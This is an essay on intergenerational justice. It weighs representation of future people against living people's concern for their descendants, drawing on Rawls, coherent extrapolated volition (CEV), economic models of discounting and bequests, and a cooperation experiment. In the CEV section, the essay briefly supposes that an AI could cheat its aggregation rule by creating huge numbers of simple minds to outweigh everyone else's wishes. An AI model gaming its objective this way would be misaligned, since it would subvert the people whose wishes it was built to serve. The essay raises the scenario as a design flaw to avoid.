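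This problem is serious, but it isn't unique to the assembly. Arrhenius and Andersson report that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner raised a similar difficulty for Rawls's later solution, in which contemporaries choose the rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. There too, the choices of earlier generations can determine how many later generations there will be. Even if future people are left out of the meeting, their number still depends on what the participants decide.

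Hubin's doubt that the parties could agree at all is also less damaging than it looks. Parties who know nothing about themselves all have the same reasons, so a strict rule that appeals to one should appeal to all. They might agree on a rule too harsh for anyone to follow, but that is a different problem.

Another of Hubin's objections starts from a different circumstance of justice. Following David Hume, Rawls required that people be similar enough in power that no one can dominate the rest. Earlier generations can harm later ones without being harmed in return. Hume thought that where power is so unequal, the strong owe the weak only kindness. Hubin argues that anyone who takes the condition seriously can't extend justice to all generations as Rawls did, though he doesn't insist on Hume's conclusion.

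Thompson drew the opposite conclusion from inequality. He argued that the less people can resist, the more others are tempted to abuse them, so women needed the protection of political rights. If people without power had no claim to justice, a husband strong enough to dominate his wife completely would owe her kindness but not justice. It seems more reasonable to reject the power requirement than to accept this.

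### What the representatives would ask for

Even a good representative would have to know what future people want. In his later work, Rawls based his list of primary goods on ideas in the public culture of a modern democracy. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that the same method would have produced a rather different list two hundred years ago. It may well produce a different list two hundred years from now, so a representative who used today's list could press for the wrong things.

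A defender of Rawls could answer that some ideals last, such as the ideal of citizens as free and equal. But people can keep an ideal and interpret it differently. Rawls thought that free people can reconsider and give up any of their aims. The philosopher Michael Sandel replied that some aims come from a person's community and are part of who she is, and that someone who could give up all of them would have no character. If people in 2200 agree with Sandel, they may value individual choice less and keeping a community together more.

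Future people's society may also stop being a democracy. Arrhenius and Andersson compare one person born before such a change with another born after it. It would be unjust to the first person if we made them suffer by using up too many natural resources now. Arrhenius and Andersson see no reason why it would be less unjust to the second, who did nothing to cause the change.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Whatever people near Ignace believe in 2200, they will want drinking water that doesn't make them ill, and a representative could safely insist on it. She would know much less about their tastes, so on those matters she could ask for money with no restrictions on its use. The uncertainty is no reason to rely on the concern of parents and grandparents instead, because they face it too, and they also have their own money at stake.

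### Joining the extrapolation at birth

Some critics of CEV want to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer. They compare ordinary CEV with two plans that nobody proposes. One would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds the AI, and the other only the wishes of men. Men might give women's interests the same weight as their own if they thought long enough under good conditions. But women would be the ones harmed if men didn't, so hardly anyone would accept the plan if everybody could be included.

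The plan to extrapolate only men repeats James Mill's argument that women don't need a vote because their interests are included in those of their fathers or husbands, except that the men would be better informed. The comparison applies to future people as well as to animals, because in both cases those excluded depend on what others turn out to want.

The critics' other evidence applies less well to future people. They point to factory farming as a sign that people may care little about animals even after reflection, but no society treats its grandchildren that way. They also worry that anyone could easily copy digital minds, so neglect might cause suffering on an enormous scale. This applies to future people only if some of them are digital.

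Under their proposal, the AI acts at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of everyone who then exists, and it adds newcomers as they arrive. The critics considered counting everyone who would exist after the AI had acted, but the AI could then cheat by creating huge numbers of simple minds whose easily satisfied wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Under the rule they prefer, those already included decide who comes into existence, knowing that newcomers will also count.

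This would improve on a base that never changes. A child born a week after the AI started would join the base at birth. If someone created a population of suffering beings, the beings' wish for the suffering to stop would count from the beginning, and the AI could step in.

This rule would not help where the damage is irreversible. If the people alive in 2050 wanted to clear the last old forests, a woman born in 2100 would join too late to object. Until her birth she would have to rely on their concern for her, as under ordinary CEV. She would have about as much say as democracy already gives the children of Ignace, who will be able to vote on later questions but not on the one their parents settled in 2024. Hubinger's two-stage proposal might give her more, since it could include everyone who counts as human regardless of when they live.

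The critics concede that attempting their version at all may be unwise. A small mistake in how the AI weighed the suffering of new minds could do vast harm, because the AI might create many of them. People who preferred ordinary CEV might also resist, and animals and digital minds could end up worse off than if nobody had tried. Resistance might be milder if the proposal covered only future humans, since many of the people it added would be the objectors' own descendants.

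## Whether caring for one's own descendants protects everyone's

Parents and grandparents favor their own descendants, unlike a guardian who speaks for one future person and has nobody else to favor. Their concern therefore protects everyone only if every future person has someone among the parties who cares about them.

### Four neighbors and a reservoir

Suppose that Alice, Ben, Carla and Dan must decide how to divide their reservoir's water among the farms below it. Their children will inherit the farms but have no vote. Alice has a daughter, Amy, and Ben has a son, Bill. Carla has no children and isn't close to anyone else's. Dan has one daughter, Dora, but he stopped caring what happens to her after they fell out. A new channel would take water from Dora's farm and send it to Amy's and Bill's. All four owners are old and don't expect the channel to affect their own lives.

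| Party | Child | Effect on the child | Value to the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Amy | +10 | +10 |
| Ben | Bill | +10 | +10 |
| Carla | none | none | 0 |
| Dan | Dora | −30 | 0 |

The children lose 10 in total, but Alice and Ben vote for the channel and the others abstain. Requiring unanimous consent wouldn't stop the channel, because nobody objects. Dora's unborn children would be just as unprotected, since Dan takes no interest in them either.

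Rawls's coverage condition fails here only for Dora, because nobody in her parents' generation cares about her. Carla's childlessness doesn't violate the condition, because it leaves no child without someone who cares about them. If Carla came to care about Dora, the condition would be met.

If Dan made up with his daughter, the condition would hold. He could then block the channel if the decision required unanimous consent, but he would lose a majority vote by two to one. Dora would also lose if the three children took a majority vote themselves. Concern can give her a defender, but what the defender can do depends on the decision rule.

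### What the veil of ignorance adds

Behind a veil of ignorance, each of the four neighbors has an equal chance of turning out to be any of them. If Dan loves Dora, the channel is worth (10 + 10 + 0 − 30)/4 = −2.5 to each of them on average, so they reject it. Alice's partiality to Amy does no harm, because Alice doesn't know which neighbor she is.

If Dan doesn't care about Dora, the average is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = +5, and the parties accept it. Rawls's parties would look at the worst case instead of the average, but they would decide the same way, because the worst case is −30 if Dan cares and 0 if he doesn't. So the veil makes the parties impartial among themselves, but they are impartial among the children only if someone cares about each child.

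Even that isn't quite enough. Suppose Dan loves Dora and Carla becomes devoted to Amy. Amy's gain then counts twice, and the average rises from −2.5 to 0. Behind the veil, a child's interests count for more when more people care about her, and Rawls's condition allows this because it requires only that each child have at least one such person.

Rawls's theory partly avoids this problem because his parties choose general principles rather than particular water channels. A rule that protects the whole next generation covers Dora whether or not Dan loves her, and Hubin's insurance argument leads to such a rule. But Hubin's parties are self-interested, and a rule that protected only children whom somebody loved would demand less of them. They might reject the narrower rule as too hard to administer, but then Dora would be protected for administrative reasons rather than because they recognized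 her claim.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no veil of ignorance. An AI that extrapolated the four neighbors' wishes would start with Alice as she is, including her love for Amy. Reflection might lead Dan to forgive his daughter or make Alice ashamed of taking the water. But learning more facts needn't make anyone impartial, because preferring your own child isn't a factual mistake. Mogensen observes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, though he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status.

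Mogensen also gives an example in which people pool their partial concerns. Kasei, Nikki and Zoya are drowning. Kasei's mother and Nikki's mother can't save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two people. Neither mother has any reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, a stranger to them all. Yet it seems clear that together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki.

He uses the example to argue that living people as a group may favor the next generation over later ones, because the next generation are "our children." As a group, the living are the parents of nearly everyone in the next generation. But Dora is in no better position than Zoya, even though Dan is Dora's parent too.

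### When families merge

The best reply in defense of family concern is that families intermarry. If Bill is equally likely to marry Amy or Dora, Ben's grandchildren will inherit either two farms that gained 10 each or one that gained 10 and one that lost 30. The average change is zero, so Ben has no reason to want the channel for his grandchildren's sake.

Concern for one's own descendants protects other people's descendants more when a policy harms more people. In a town of a thousand families, Ben's son Bill will almost certainly not marry Dora, so Ben can ignore harm to her. A policy that harmed half the girls in town would threaten Ben's grandchildren however large the town was. Even then, Ben could ignore harm to girls from a group his family never married into.

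Over a longer period, the families mix much more thoroughly. If everyone has two children, a person has 2ⁿ lines of descent after *n* generations and passes on an average share of 1/2ⁿ along each.

| Generations ahead | Lines of descent | Share along each line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 1 in 8.6 billion | 1 |

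The total share across all of Alice's descendants in a generation never falls from one generation to the next. If her concern for each descendant matched that descendant's share, she would care as much about the whole tenth generation as about her own two children together. By the 33rd generation, she would have more lines of descent than there are people alive today. Many of those lines must therefore lead to the same people, and each of these people would have the combined share from all the lines leading to them.

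In 1999, the statistician Joseph Chang calculated that in a population of *N* people who mate at random, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂*N* generations earlier, which is 20 generations for a million people. Hawks, in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, applies the calculation to the future. If the population stays at eight billion, at least one person alive now will be an ancestor of everyone alive about 33 generations from now, or in roughly a thousand years.

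Real people tend to marry within their own region and social group, which slows the mixing. *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) included such barriers in its models and still found a recent common ancestor. Their simulation put this person at around 55 CE, or 1415 BCE on very conservative assumptions, according to *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006).

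For family concern, a more important date is when the lines of descent had fully merged, so that everyone alive then was an ancestor either of everyone living today or of no one living today. In the simulation, this was about 2000 BCE, or 5353 BCE on the conservative assumptions. If families merge at the same pace in future, anyone alive today who still has descendants in 4,000 to 7,400 years will be an ancestor of everyone then alive. Hawks thinks the migrations of the last 500 years connected the world's families more than any earlier ones did, so the pace may well be faster.

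This supports the premise that everyone affected has some party who cares about them. A voter who cared about all her descendants would care about everyone alive during more than nine-tenths of the 100,000 years that Finland's regulator considered.

But the merging of families helps least in the near generations, where family feeling is strongest. Rawls and Hubin both relied on concern that reaches a generation or two, and over that period most families are still separate. The family that moves to Ignace from another province in 2090 and the town's own children will probably have no common ancestor among the voters of 2024. Merging also gives Dora herself no ancestors who care about her, though it may give her distant descendants many.

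It is also unclear whether such remote descent gives anyone a reason to care. The shares in the table are only averages, and Hawks thinks that most living people have probably inherited no DNA from their most recent common ancestor. Mogensen avoids relying on genes by defining kinship as whatever relationships give the people we recognize as family reasons to favor one another. But a descendant 33 generations away may hardly count as kin on that definition.

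### If linked families really looked after one another

Economists can test how much protection the links between families provide. In 1974 Robert Barro argued that a family whose members care about their children behaves like one person who lives forever. If the government borrows to cut Alice's taxes and will later tax Amy to repay the debt, Alice saves the tax cut and leaves it to Amy. The borrowing then doesn't change what either of them can spend.

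*Is Everything Neutral?* (Bernheim and Bagwell, 1986) takes Barro's assumptions and adds that a child has two parents, usually from unrelated families. Suppose Alice and Ben both plan to leave money to the same grandchild. If the government takes $100 from Alice and gives it to Ben, she leaves the child $100 less and he leaves $100 more, so everyone ends up with what they would have had without the transfer.

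Such links form long chains, because Ben also shares descendants with other families, who share descendants with still others. Bernheim and Bagwell estimated that if 25 million couples each had links to ten others through their grandchildren, and people married at random, only about 1,100 couples on average would fall outside the main network. If only links through children counted, more than 86 percent of couples would still belong to it.

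If money flowed freely along these chains, modest transfers between any two people in the network would make no difference, and even taxes on work and the prices of goods would stop mattering. Bernheim and Bagwell thought this was plainly false, so they concluded that one of Barro's assumptions must be badly wrong and that the world is not even approximately made up of families of this kind.

Their result also counts against the reply from shared ancestry. If linked families looked after one another in this way, a channel that took some of Dora's water would do her no lasting harm, because gifts along the chain would make up for her loss. But taxes and transfers do change how people live, so people are not making those gifts. Bernheim and Bagwell suspected that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than learn that a brother or sister had won it. In Barro's model they would have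 no preference, because their parents would adjust their gifts to even things out.

Having descendants in common is clearly not enough to make people behave as one family, but this evidence doesn't prove that they are indifferent to their relatives. Many parents have nothing to spare, and some may enjoy giving more than they care about its results. The evidence also concerns money, and people might protect a distant cousin from poison without sharing a lottery prize with him.

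Some links between families would also be too weak to transfer much money. Bernheim and Bagwell imagine two castes joined by a single marriage. That couple would have to pass on every gift between the two groups, and their own money would soon run out.

### Sixteen great-great-grandparents

Sharing descendants also weakens each ancestor's reason to provide for them. A child four generations from now will have 16 great-great-grandparents, if none of her ancestors marry their relatives. Suppose it costs $160 today to protect her from a flood, and each of the 16 would pay up to $30. Together they value her safety at $480, three times what it costs, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the other 15 to pay. They can't easily agree to split the cost, because they don't know they will share a descendant. Ten generations ahead, a child may have 1,024 ancestors in the present generation.

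Bernheim and Bagwell show that links between families can discourage the gifts they were supposed to encourage. In their example, a large population has three generations, and the second will give generously to the third. Because families are linked, those gifts spread any extra wealth across everyone. A woman in the first generation who leaves $1,000 to her children therefore gives up $1,000 but hardly changes what her own descendants consume. She and everyone like her leave nothing, even though they care about their descendants exactly as much as the second generation does. Bernheim and Bagwell don't offer this as a description of real families.

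The economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin found a similar problem in the 1960s without relying on shared descendants. They assumed only that people care a great deal about their own heirs and a little about everyone else's. Sen called it the *isolation paradox*, because nobody would save more alone, although everyone would agree to save more if the others did too.

Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, extends their model to many generations. There are *N* families, and each can leave wealth only to its own heirs. A person gives weight α_D to the next generation of her own family, weight α_C to the next generation of all other families combined, and the rest to her own consumption. If each family decides separately, the fraction of its wealth that it saves is

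s = α_D + α_C² / [(N − 1)(1 − α_D − α_C) + α_C].

If the families agree on a common saving rate, they save α_D + α_C, where α_D is the weight a person gives to their own heirs and α_C is the weight they give to everybody else's. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the common rate is 0.6.

| Number of families | Saving if each decides separately | Saving if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 60% |
| 11 | 41% | 60% |
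| Very many | 40% | 60% |

When Alice saves for Amy, she also benefits Ben, who cares slightly about Amy, but she ignores this benefit when she decides alone. In a large society, people's concern for other families' children has almost no effect on how much they save, even if it makes up a third of their concern for the next generation, as in this example.

People's savings therefore understate how much they care about future people. In his climate model, the economist William Nordhaus reduces the weight of future welfare by 1.5 percent a year, a rate he based on market behavior. Nesje calculates that if concern for other families' heirs adds 20 percent to the concern that saving reveals, the rate should be 0.9 percent. The lower rate raises the weight of welfare a century from now by 81 percent.

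Marglin combined this argument with the view that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of people now alive. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes a common version of this view, on which democratic ideals require a government to weigh the future as its citizens do in their private decisions. Marglin's model shows that this requirement doesn't follow, because citizens who save little on their own may want the government to make everybody save more. A government can therefore do a good deal for future people while reflecting only the preferences of the living.

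An agreement among families can't do more for future people than the living want, however. If families in Nesje's model gave no weight to their own children or to other families' children, they would agree to save nothing. This would count as efficient, because efficiency in the model depends only on the present generation's preferences. Families could also give weight to other families' children overall but none to Dora, if everybody's concern happened to fall on other people.

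### A vote that binds everyone

Rawls's parties avoid the free-rider problem by choosing one rule for everybody. An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes could also apply one policy to everyone. Real people need some way to hold one another to a rule, and a 2014 experiment tested whether voting would work.

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues put players into groups of five, with each group standing for a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow.

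When players decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two pools lasted to the third generation and none to the fourth.

In another 20 games, each player voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived to the end. A selfish player would still have voted for 20 units, since saving did not benefit the current group, but three moderate players could now overrule two greedy ones.

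If 68 percent of players are moderate and groups of five form at random, all five members will be moderate only about 15 percent of the time, but at least three will be moderate about 81 percent of the time. The vote also changed how people behaved, raising the share of moderate players to 88 percent. At that share, about 99 percent of groups would have a moderate majority.

Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to players who are willing to hold back but don't want others to take advantage of them. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, called this an assurance problem, in which people will do their part if they know that others will. Restraining greedy players takes something stronger than assurance, because they would take 20 units whatever the others did.

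The experimenters therefore tried a vote that bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' actual choices, only 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everybody. This is discouraging for shared descendants, because their ancestors may live all over the world, and a vote in one country does not bind most of those ancestors.

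The later groups in the experiment were other players, not anyone's children, so the moderate players' restraint is evidence of consideration for strangers rather than family love. This is encouraging for the general reply because it suggests that many people's concern isn't limited to their own families. But the sacrifice was at most 10 units in a game, and the next group was due to play soon. The vote also relied on most players already having goodwill, since with three greedy players out of five, the same rule would have emptied the pool.

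The game was also easier than the neighbors' decision because the pool refilled for all five successors or for none, so nobody could help one of them at the expense of another. Some real goods work the same way. If Amy and Dora drank from the same well, Alice couldn't keep Amy's water clean without keeping Dora's clean too, so Dora would benefit even though nobody loved her. But Alice and Ben can send the reservoir's water to some farms and not others, and a binding vote would let them take Dora's share.

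## How far into the future the concern reaches, and with what weight

Suppose an old mine above the four neighbors' reservoir will start to leak ten generations from now. Alice's generation could seal it by giving up 10 units of welfare, but later generations won't be able to reach the shaft. The leak would reduce the welfare of the people living then by 100 units. Even if they are all Alice's descendants and she cares about them all, she will accept the loss of 10 units only if she gives their welfare at least a tenth of the weight she gives her own.

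Economists use a *discount factor* to describe how concern fades over generations. It is the number by which someone multiplies the weight they give to welfare for each generation further into the future. A factor of 1 gives every generation equal weight, and a factor of 0.5 halves the weight with each generation.

### Caring about a child's welfare or only about her consumption

Barro's model of the family, from *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, shows how concern could travel further than anyone's affection. Call the welfare that generation *t* gets from its own consumption uₜ, and its total welfare Uₜ. In the form that Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, gives the model, when the population is constant each generation gives the next one's total welfare a weight of *b*:

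Uₜ = uₜ + bUₜ₊₁

Amy's total welfare includes her concern for her own children, so if Alice cares about Amy's total welfare, she cares about Amy's children too. Writing out the chain gives

U₀ = u₀ + bu₁ + b²u₂ + b³u₃ + …

Generation *t* therefore gets a weight of bᵗ. If *b* is 0.5, generation 10 gets a weight of about 0.001. Alice then values sealing the mine at 0.1 units, so she won't give up 10 units to seal it.

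A parent might instead care only about what her children themselves consume. In that case, Uₜ = uₜ + buₜ₊₁, and she gives no weight to generations after her children's, however strongly she cares about her children. Suppose Alice leaves Amy $100 and Amy puts $40 of it aside for her baby. If Alice cares about Amy's total welfare, she will be glad that Amy could do this. If she cares only about Amy's consumption, the $40 matters no more to her than if Amy had thrown it away.

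Concern for total welfare can also fail to reach later generations, because the weight is a product and becomes zero if any factor is zero. If Amy's grandson feels as little for his children as Dan does for Dora, Alice's concern stops with him. Hubin doubted that the chain works at all, since parents may not identify with descendants many generations away. A chain of actual gifts is even more fragile because it requires people to care enough about their children to leave them a bequest, as *Debt Versus Tax Financing of Government Spending* explains in discussing Barro's argument.

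A grandmother can also care about her granddaughter directly, not just for her son's sake. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) models people who care directly about the total welfare of every later generation. In the simplest version, generation *t*'s total welfare has a direct weight of γαᵗ. The weight on its consumption is then βδᵗ, where β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α.

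If α = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the grandmother gives her son's consumption a weight of 0.3. Her granddaughter's gets 0.24, of which 0.15 is direct and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 comes through the girl's father. The weight falls by a fifth with each generation, so generation 10 gets 0.04. If the grandmother cared directly only about her son, with the same weight of 0.3, generation 10 would get 0.000006.

Direct concern reaches much further, but it also leads to disagreement. The grandmother gives her granddaughter's consumption 80 percent of the weight she gives her son's. Her son, who has the same kind of feelings, gives his daughter's consumption only 30 percent of the weight he gives his own. So the grandmother wants him to leave his daughter more than he is willing to, although she would do the same in his place.

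Galperti and Strulovici prove that this bias arises whenever people care directly about the total welfare of all later generations and expect those generations to feel as they do. So people alive today might sincerely want strict limits on water use to begin with their children, and those children, in turn, might want the limits to begin with their own children. A government that answers only to the living would share both their concern and this bias, so Galperti and Strulovici suggest that committing the government in advance may be worthwhile.

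### When a small weight is enough

Concern that fades quickly can still protect distant people if every generation can act for the next. Suppose that each generation must give up 10 units to clean the reservoir's filters, and that this saves the next generation 30. If *b* is 0.5, each generation values that saving at 15, so it cleans the filters. Generation 10 gets clean water even though Alice gave it a weight of only 0.001.

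The mine is a harder case because only Alice's generation can act. For problems like this, *b* has to be very close to 1, as the weights below show for 25-year generations.

| Discount factor *b* | After 250 years | After 1,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹²⁰⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.015 | 10⁻¹⁸³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

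The last column is the shorter of the periods over which Finland's regulator assessed its repository. A parent who gave each generation 99 percent of the weight of the one before would be extraordinarily devoted, yet her concern for people at the end of that period would be practically zero. The earlier calculation about shared ancestors avoided this problem only because it kept Alice's total concern the same in every generation, which is equivalent to setting *b* at 1.

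### Adding seats

Now suppose that each generation also has a seat, and that generation *s*'s seat has a weight of aˢ. Alice's generation has a weight of 1, her children's *a*, her grandchildren's a², and so on. Each seat speaks for its holders' total welfare, including their concern for their descendants. Generation *t* then gets a total weight of

aᵗ + aᵗ⁻¹b + aᵗ⁻²b² + … + bᵗ

The first term comes from the generation's own seat, and the others come from every earlier generation's concern. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.5, the weights are as follows.

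| Generation | Concern alone | Seats alone | Seats and concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

Sealing the mine is worth 0.1 units if only concern is counted, 35 if only seats are counted, and 78 if both are, so adding seats reverses the decision. Counting concern alone would have led to sealing the mine only if *b* had been about 0.8 or more.

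Of the 0.78, generation 10's own seat contributes 0.35, its parents' seat 0.19 and its grandparents' seat 0.11. The parents of the people who will drink the water will care about them very much, but if those parents have no seat, their concern affects the decision only through the same chain of concern that starts with Alice and weakens with each generation.

Caplin and Leahy (2000) prove in *The Social Discount Rate* that, under very general conditions, a planner who gives any weight to later points of view must discount the future less than one who considers only the present point of view, a policy they call "dictatorship of the present." Their model follows one person through successive periods and treats the self in each period as a separate individual, but the mathematics also applies to generations.

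The proof assumes that people don't value the past too highly. If *b* is 0.5, Alice values her own consumption twice as much as Amy's. For Amy to agree with her about every trade-off, Amy would have to value Alice's consumption twice as much as her own. Amy's seat would then change nothing, but few daughters feel this way. In Caplin and Leahy's version, a thirty-year-old would have to care more about an apple she ate when she was three than about one she could eat today.

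Caplin and Leahy also show that far into the future, the weight falls at the slower of the two rates, the planner's or the people's. Seats therefore help distant generations most when the weight given to the seats fades more slowly than people's concern for their descendants. If *a* were 0.4 in the example, seats would still raise everyone's weight, but in the long run that weight would halve with each generation, as it does without seats.

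### Do seats and concern count people twice?

Amy's weight of 1.4 looks suspicious. She gets 0.9 from her own seat and 0.5 because her mother loves her, so she counts for more than her mother does. Eden cites Dworkin, Milgrom and Sher for the view that a planner should ignore what people want for others, because those others already count in their own right. On this view, Alice's seat would give weight only to Alice.

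Eden also reports a reply from Debraj Ray, who thinks that parents feel real pleasure when their children are happy and real pain when their children are unhappy. If a planner counts Alice's pleasure in music, it is odd to leave out her pleasure in Amy's life. Caplin and Leahy argue similarly that someone can experience the same good several times, by looking forward to it, enjoying it and remembering it. A planner can count all of these experiences without making an accounting mistake.

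This reply is convincing for Amy but much less so for generation 10, whose lives Alice will never see. Alice's pleasure in their lives depends on what she believes about them, so she would be just as happy if the neighbors falsely told her they had sealed the mine.

Eden answers that the dispute hardly matters if the planner also counts earlier generations. Amy gets extra weight because Alice loves her, but Alice also gets extra weight because her own parents loved her. Suppose the line of ancestors goes back without limit, and each generation's seat weighs 0.9 times as much as the one before. Alice's total weight then rises from 1 to 2.25 and Amy's from 1.4 to 2.025, which is 0.9 times Alice's. Generation 10 gets 0.35 times Alice's weight, the same as it would from seats alone.

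The exact result requires *a* to be greater than *b*, the population to grow at a constant rate, and people to care about each child just as much however many children they have. Eden then uses more realistic population growth and finds that family concern still has a negligible effect on the planner's ranking.

A more controversial assumption is that the wishes of the dead still count. Eden suggests that a planner who once committed to a plan partly to reassure earlier generations would keep to it after those generations died, acting as if their wishes still mattered. But the parties in a vote or in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) are all alive. If they added seats for future people but none for dead people, Amy would keep her extra weight.

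They could remove it by giving the later seats less weight. Caplin and Leahy show that if Alice's seat has a weight of 1 and every later seat has 1 − *b*, everybody's consumption gets equal weight, provided that people don't care about the past. Each later seat then adds exactly the weight that concern leaves out. With *b* at 0.5, Amy gets 0.5 through Alice's concern and 0.5 from her own seat. Her child gets 0.25 through Alice's concern, 0.25 through Amy's and 0.5 from its own seat.

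This solution would give Dora 0.5 and Amy 1, because Dora's father doesn't care about her. To treat the girls equally, the planner would have to find out who loves whom and give Dora a larger seat. Leaving concern out of the calculation seems simpler and fairer, and it gives both girls 0.9 in the original example. If Alice would grieve over harm to Amy, the planner can still count that grief as part of how Alice's own life goes.

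### Efficient plans that ruin descendants

The best possible plan for people who love their descendants can still be terrible for those descendants. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and social discounting*, study families who care about later generations and whose needs vary in ways nobody else can observe. A planner who wants to help families with greater needs has to discourage the others from exaggerating theirs. One way is to give a family more today in return for less for its descendants.

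Farhi and Werning find that if the planner considers only the first generation's welfare, including its concern for descendants, the efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit and drives everyone's consumption toward zero. The first generation cares about this, but it gives so little weight to very distant people that it would rather have the help now. If the planner also gives later generations some direct weight, even one that shrinks toward zero with distance, families that fall behind tend to recover and inequality settles at a stable level.

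This is strong evidence against the claim that relying on living people's concern for their descendants gives the same result as giving future people seats of their own. It comes from a model in which a planner can fix a policy for all time. No real government can do that, but an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes might come closer.

Another problem is that living people discount the future at different rates. Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.9 per generation and Ben one of 0.5, and a planner gives their wishes equal weight. The average weight is 0.7 for the next generation and 0.53 for the one after, whereas a constant factor of 0.7 would give 0.49. By generation 10 the average is 0.175, nearly all of it from Alice. This helps indirect inclusion, because a patient minority can account for most of a society's concern for the distant future. But the planner's discount factor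 is no longer constant, so a later planner who averages in the same way may want to change the plan.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, show that, except in special cases, a planner who keeps a constant discount factor and always follows the living when they all agree must copy one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. They also object that if everyone alive were selfish enough to sacrifice the environment, such a planner would have to let them.

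Under one proposal, the planner should have to follow a unanimous preference only if all later generations share it too. The planner can then use a constant discount factor and still give weight to every person in every generation. If people want different kinds of things and the plan covers a long enough period, this factor must be higher than the most patient person's. If everyone had the same tastes, it would only have to be higher than the least patient person's.

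An example suggests why tastes matter. Suppose Alice cares about forests and has a discount factor of 0.9, while Ben cares about music and has a factor of 0.5. If the planner counts Alice's own wishes, the weight on forests falls by at most a tenth per generation in the long run, and counting her descendants' wishes too can only slow the fall. Since the planner must use the same factor for everything, the factor for music is also at least 0.9.

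Feng and Ke assume, rather than prove, that future people are entitled to a say. This assumption is part of their condition that the planner must ignore nobody, which economists who think a government should reflect only the preferences of living people would reject. For those who accept the condition, the theorem shows that it is demanding, because a planner who is only as patient as the average voter doesn't meet it.

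### Richer descendants and uncertain ones

People can discount benefits to later generations without caring less about those generations. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year, so that people are about 140 times as rich after 250 years. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their welfare, an extra dollar will do a person then about 1/140 as much good as it does Alice now. She could care about that person as much as about herself and still refuse to give up a dollar to leave them $100.

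The Ramsey formula, which economists commonly use to choose a discount rate for money, separates these reasons. The rate is ρ + ηg, where ρ is the rate at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate. Only ρ measures a lack of concern, and it is the pure time preference that Rawls rejected.

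The expectation that descendants will be richer justifies leaving them less money, but not poisoning them. If the leak from the mine would kill someone, her death would be no less bad because she was rich. Her generation's wealth might help them filter the water, but then we should expect less harm, not give the harm less weight.

Uncertainty can lower or raise the weight given to future people. If there is a 5 percent chance in each generation that everyone will leave the valley for good, the chance that anyone is still there in ten generations is about 60 percent. Alice can then reasonably count the expected loss from the leak as 60 units instead of 100.

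Uncertainty about growth usually has the opposite effect. *Discounting, risk and inequality* (2014) reports that when future growth is very uncertain, the discount rate should tend to be lower, and should fall further the longer the period. Suppose descendants will certainly be twice as rich as Alice. By the same rule as before, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 to them. If they are instead equally likely to be 3.5 times as rich or half as rich, their average wealth is the same, but the expected value of the dollar rises to (0.29 + 2)/2, or about 1.14, because the dollar is worth much more to them if they are poor.

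### What people give their children

Economists have tried to measure concern from what people save and give away, and their estimates vary widely. Nordhaus's rate of 1.5 percent a year, which he based on market behavior, corresponds to a *b* of about 0.69 for a generation of 25 years. It gives generation 10 a weight of 0.024, so sealing the mine would be worth 2.4 units and Alice's generation would leave it open. If concern for other families' heirs lowers the rate to 0.9 percent, as in one of Nesje's calculations, the weight rises to 0.107 and sealing the mine is worth 10.7 units, just enough to justify the cost.

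Gifts within families suggest much less concern. Altonji and Villanueva, in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimate that American parents pass on 2 or 3 cents of each extra dollar they have to spend over their lifetimes in bequests, and about 2 cents in earlier gifts to adult children. In Nesje's model, families who care only about their own heirs pass on a share *b* of their wealth. Taken literally, 5 cents in the dollar would make *b* about 0.05 and give generation 10 a weight of about one in ten trillion.

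That reading is too literal. The estimate leaves out what parents spend on children who are still growing up, often a family's largest gift. Parents may also expect their adult children to be richer than themselves. The share rises with parents' income, as it would if many parents wanted to give more but couldn't afford to.

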